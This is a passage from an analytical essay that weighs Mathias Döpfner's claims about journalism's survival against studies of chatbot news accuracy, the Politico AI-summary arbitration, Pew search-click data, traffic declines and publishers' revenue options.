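That figure includes sourcing problems as well as factual errors. Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers, often because the page an assistant cited did not support its claim. Significant inaccuracies affected 20%. Gemini raised the average, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other assistants.

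Still, some of the errors were basic. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope weeks after he died, and Perplexity made up quotations about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham.

The broadcasters had a stake in the result, since they were judging products that compete with them and the EBU used the findings to call for action by regulators. But the share of answers in which BBC journalists found a significant problem still fell, from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later.

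Newer models did better when *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots over 14 days in February 2026. The test used 2,100 questions in six languages, each with five possible answers, about details in BBC articles published the same day. The chatbots chose correctly 88.1% of the time overall, with Gemini 3 Flash at 95.6% and GPT-5 at 85.0%. All six did worst in Hindi, where they often answered from English-language pages that gave different details.

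When the researchers repeated the test on a single day in April without the five answer options, accuracy fell from about 87% to about 70%. The lower figure is probably a better guide to ordinary use, because readers don't usually give a chatbot answers to choose from.

To imitate readers who misremember things, the researchers also added one false detail to questions about American and Canadian news. The four leading models in this part of the test had scored between 88% and 96% on normal questions. With the false details, Grok 4 scored 70% and GPT-5 scored 19%, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers.

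More than 70% of the errors in the main test happened because a chatbot found the wrong source or no useful source. When it found a correct one, it almost always gave the right answer. Without web search, accuracy dropped to between 51% and 61%. This supports the distinction in Döpfner's letter, because the chatbots were good at passing on the news only if someone had reported it and they could find the report.

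Other tests in 2026 gave mixed results:

- Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).
- The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes many reliable answers, but also outdated facts and rules for one part of the UK presented as if they applied everywhere.
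- The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested responses to false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, as Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reported. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

The gap between Forum AI's results and those of Suzgun and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because Forum AI counted an answer as wrong if it contained any factual error, whereas Suzgun and colleagues asked for a single fact. An answer that makes ten claims has ten chances to contain an error, and a news summary is closer to that than to an answer that states one fact.

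Döpfner predicted how AI would compare with people, but neither the EBU nor Suzgun and colleagues had journalists answer the same questions under time pressure. Tired sub-editors rewriting agency reports late at night make mistakes too. AI companies have also released stronger models since February 2026. Döpfner was probably right by then about looking up one fact in a well-covered story, but the tests give less reason to trust a longer, unchecked summary.

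### The unedited summaries at Politico

During the Democratic National Convention and the vice-presidential debate in 2024, Axel Springer's Politico ran AI-written "Live Summaries" near the top of its homepage without human editing. It also gave paying subscribers a tool called Capitol AI Report-Builder, which produced 500-word policy reports that no editor reviewed, with headlines and citations to articles by Politico's journalists.

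Politico's journalists took the company to arbitration through their union, the PEN Guild. The arbitrator found factual errors, missing context and breaches of house style in the live summaries, and "glaring errors" and misinterpretations in the reports, according to the NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). Before the ruling, the union alleged that one summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's style guide barred, and that the site attributed political actions to the wrong people. It also complained that Politico quietly removed these errors instead of issuing corrections, Talking Biz News reported.

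The arbitrator ruled on 26 November 2025 that Politico had broken its union contract, which required 60 days' notice and negotiations before introducing AI tools that would materially affect journalists' jobs, and human oversight of AI used in newsgathering. He wrote that AI was "the clear winner" if the goal was speed and accuracy and accountability could be sacrificed. But if accuracy was the baseline, AI as Politico had used it could not yet "rival the hallmarks of human output". After months of talks, Politico agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to bring back Live Summaries, according to the NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*.

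These details come from the union, which won the case. Ponsford (2025), in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'*, also relied on the union for the arbitrator's findings. The ruling was about a contract and tools launched in 2024, so it is weak evidence about what AI can do now. It is better evidence about management, because Politico published without consulting editors who could have caught the errors. Report-Builder also misread Politico's own reporting, so a publisher with good original work can still produce bad summaries of it.

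### Clicks and the cost of a scoop

Döpfner's argument about survival would still have a gap even if AI summaries were perfect, because a search engine or chatbot can give away the main finding of a scoop that another company paid for. Newspapers have long rewritten each other's scoops, and copyright generally protects a story's wording, not its facts. But a rival newspaper needed staff and time to rewrite a story and mostly reached its own readers, while an AI summary reaches people when they look for the story.

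Blocking AI companies from a website may not protect its publisher much. The BBC tells their software not to copy its pages and has threatened legal action against companies that do. Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC in the test by Suzgun and colleagues, yet it correctly answered 90.4% of questions based on BBC articles. It must have found most of the facts in other outlets that had repeated the BBC's reporting or covered the same events. An exclusive would be harder to find elsewhere until another outlet repeated it.

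The best-known figures on lost readers come from the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation. It tracked the web browsing of 900 adults in the United States in March 2025, including 68,879 Google searches. *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) reports that when a results page had an AI summary, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits and on a link inside the summary in only 1%. When there was no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

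These figures do not prove that the summaries caused people to click less, because Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of search than for others. Only 8% of searches of one or two words produced a summary, compared with 53% of searches of ten words or more. Someone who types the name of a newspaper wants to visit its site and will click. Someone who types a full question may have been satisfied with a line of text on the results page even before AI summaries existed, so some of the gap would exist without them.

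Pew also had to reconstruct what people had seen by running the searches again in April, by which time Google might have added or removed a summary. The study covered all kinds of searches, and news is a small part of them. A stronger test would show summaries to a random half of users making the same searches.

When income depends on search visits, original work can be more exposed than aggregation, the reverse of what Döpfner predicted. In an invented example, a story costs €8,000 to report and earns €10,000 from search visits when readers click in 15% of searches, for a profit of €2,000. If the summaries did cause the whole difference, they would cut clicks to 8% of searches, and the story would earn about €5,300 and lose about €2,700. Another outlet that spent €500 on rewriting the story could lose the same share of its visits and still make money.

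The example assumes that every search for the story brings up a summary, but only 18% of searches in Pew's data did. At that rate, the story would earn about €9,200 and stay profitable. It would lose money if summaries appeared on more than about 43% of searches.

As of June 2026, Google mostly kept AI summaries off searches for hard news but showed them for searches about the background to the news, according to the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026). A scoop may therefore be fairly safe on the day it appears, while the explanatory articles that follow it are not. Google could remove this protection by changing which searches get summaries.

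Even so, visits from Google to more than 2,500 news sites fell by 33% between November 2024 and November 2025, and by 38% in the United States, according to figures from the analytics company Chartbeat cited in Nation Thailand's *Social media overtakes news websites as AI reshapes global media*. A fall of a third would cut the hypothetical story's earnings to about €6,700, again less than it cost.

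AI is unlikely to be the only cause. The Reuters Institute also found that people under 35 had become less likely to use search as their main way to find news, and that more people were getting news from social media and video. News executives expected Google traffic to fall by 43% over the next three years.

Chatbots such as ChatGPT are a smaller threat to publishers for now. In the same survey, 10% of people used them for news each week, up from 7% in 2025, but use did not rise in Germany, the United Kingdom or the United States. Only 1% called AI their main source of news.

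It is also unclear how many readers chatbots keep from publishers. Across 27 countries, 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines. Most of that difference exists because few people use chatbots for news. Among those who do, 42% said they always or often clicked through, GIJN reported. This is far above the 1% that Pew recorded for links in Google's summaries, but Pew tracked what people did, whereas these respondents described their own habits, and people tend to remember being more diligent than they were.

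### Subscriptions, direct readers and licence fees

The best reply on Döpfner's behalf is that a publisher need not depend on search visits. If the hypothetical story that lost about €2,700 persuaded 27 readers to subscribe at €100 a year, they would cover the loss. Readers who open a newspaper's app every morning also see the story without going through Google.

There is some evidence that readers will pay for journalism they value. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 81% of people who paid for online news said they did so at least partly for the content. The group of keenest readers had shrunk but was about as willing to pay as before. Distinctive work should appeal to these people more than rewritten agency copy.

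The share of people who pay for online news was 17% across 20 countries, the same as a year earlier. Many people discover a newspaper through search long before they pay for it, and the Reuters Institute expects subscriptions to become harder to sell as fewer people arrive at publishers' sites. Welt could survive for years on its current subscribers, but it still needs a way to reach new ones.

Publishers can also charge AI companies, as Axel Springer has done with OpenAI since their December 2023 deal. Licence fees address the problem more directly than subscriptions do, because the company that benefits from the reporting helps to pay for it. How much a publisher can charge depends on whether the AI company could get the same facts elsewhere, and the results for Claude and the BBC suggest that it often can. A publisher with many exclusives should be able to ask for more, which is consistent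 with Döpfner's argument, but a local paper with one good investigation a year has little to bargain with.

The Reuters Institute gives publishers much the same advice as Döpfner did. It warns them against copying what chatbots already do and recommends distinctive journalism, including "deeper reporting that goes beyond what AI can easily replicate". This advice is a judgment about strategy, and the survey did not compare the finances of publishers that followed the advice with those of publishers that did not.

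Döpfner's claim that "only" the makers of the best original content will survive is harder to defend, because the reporting that machines can least easily replace may also be among the hardest to sell. *Resilient Journalism After Platformization* (Kramp, 2026) notes, citing earlier research, that a news outlet can stay commercially viable while cutting back its investigative and local reporting. Markets also tend to produce too little of such reporting, because a town benefits when a newspaper exposes a corrupt official even if most residents never buy the paper.

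### Whether journalists have time for original work

Döpfner's plan also requires journalists with time to find things out. Kramp, a media researcher at the University of Bremen, surveyed more than 1,000 German journalists with the DJV in 2025. They still had a strong sense of democratic mission, but their working conditions increasingly limited their ability to act on it. Kramp points to insecure work, dependence on online platforms, the effects of AI and a shortage of money for public-interest reporting.

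AI might ease journalists' shortage of time, as Döpfner hoped when he talked of delegating the boring work. Kramp cites research suggesting it can also worsen the shortage, if journalists have to check unreliable output or if managers use the hours saved to demand more articles. The survey covered journalists connected with the DJV and did not assess individual employers, so it does not show which effect AI had at Bild or Welt.

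In an interview with dpa in September 2026, Döpfner described the journalist's job much as he had in his letter. He said in *Springer-Chef Döpfner über Medien* that journalists should be driven first by curiosity and find out the facts. They could then comment as provocatively or passionately as they liked, as long as they did not try to educate their readers. He was discussing the loss of trust in the media, which he thought journalists had partly caused. Kramp's survey suggests that German journalists have plenty of motivation but need their employers to give them time to act on it.

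At a strategy meeting in Berlin in June 2025, Döpfner told about 100 executives that the company had to build a "high-margin, hyper-growth business" beyond journalism and marketing media, as "a strategic hedge", MediaPost reported. Large companies often diversify, and Axel Springer had a particular reason to, because it had agreed to give up control of the classified advertising that had earned much of its profit. But the word "hedge" suggests that he also saw a risk in relying on journalism. He kept investing in it, and within a year the company had agreed to buy the Telegraph.
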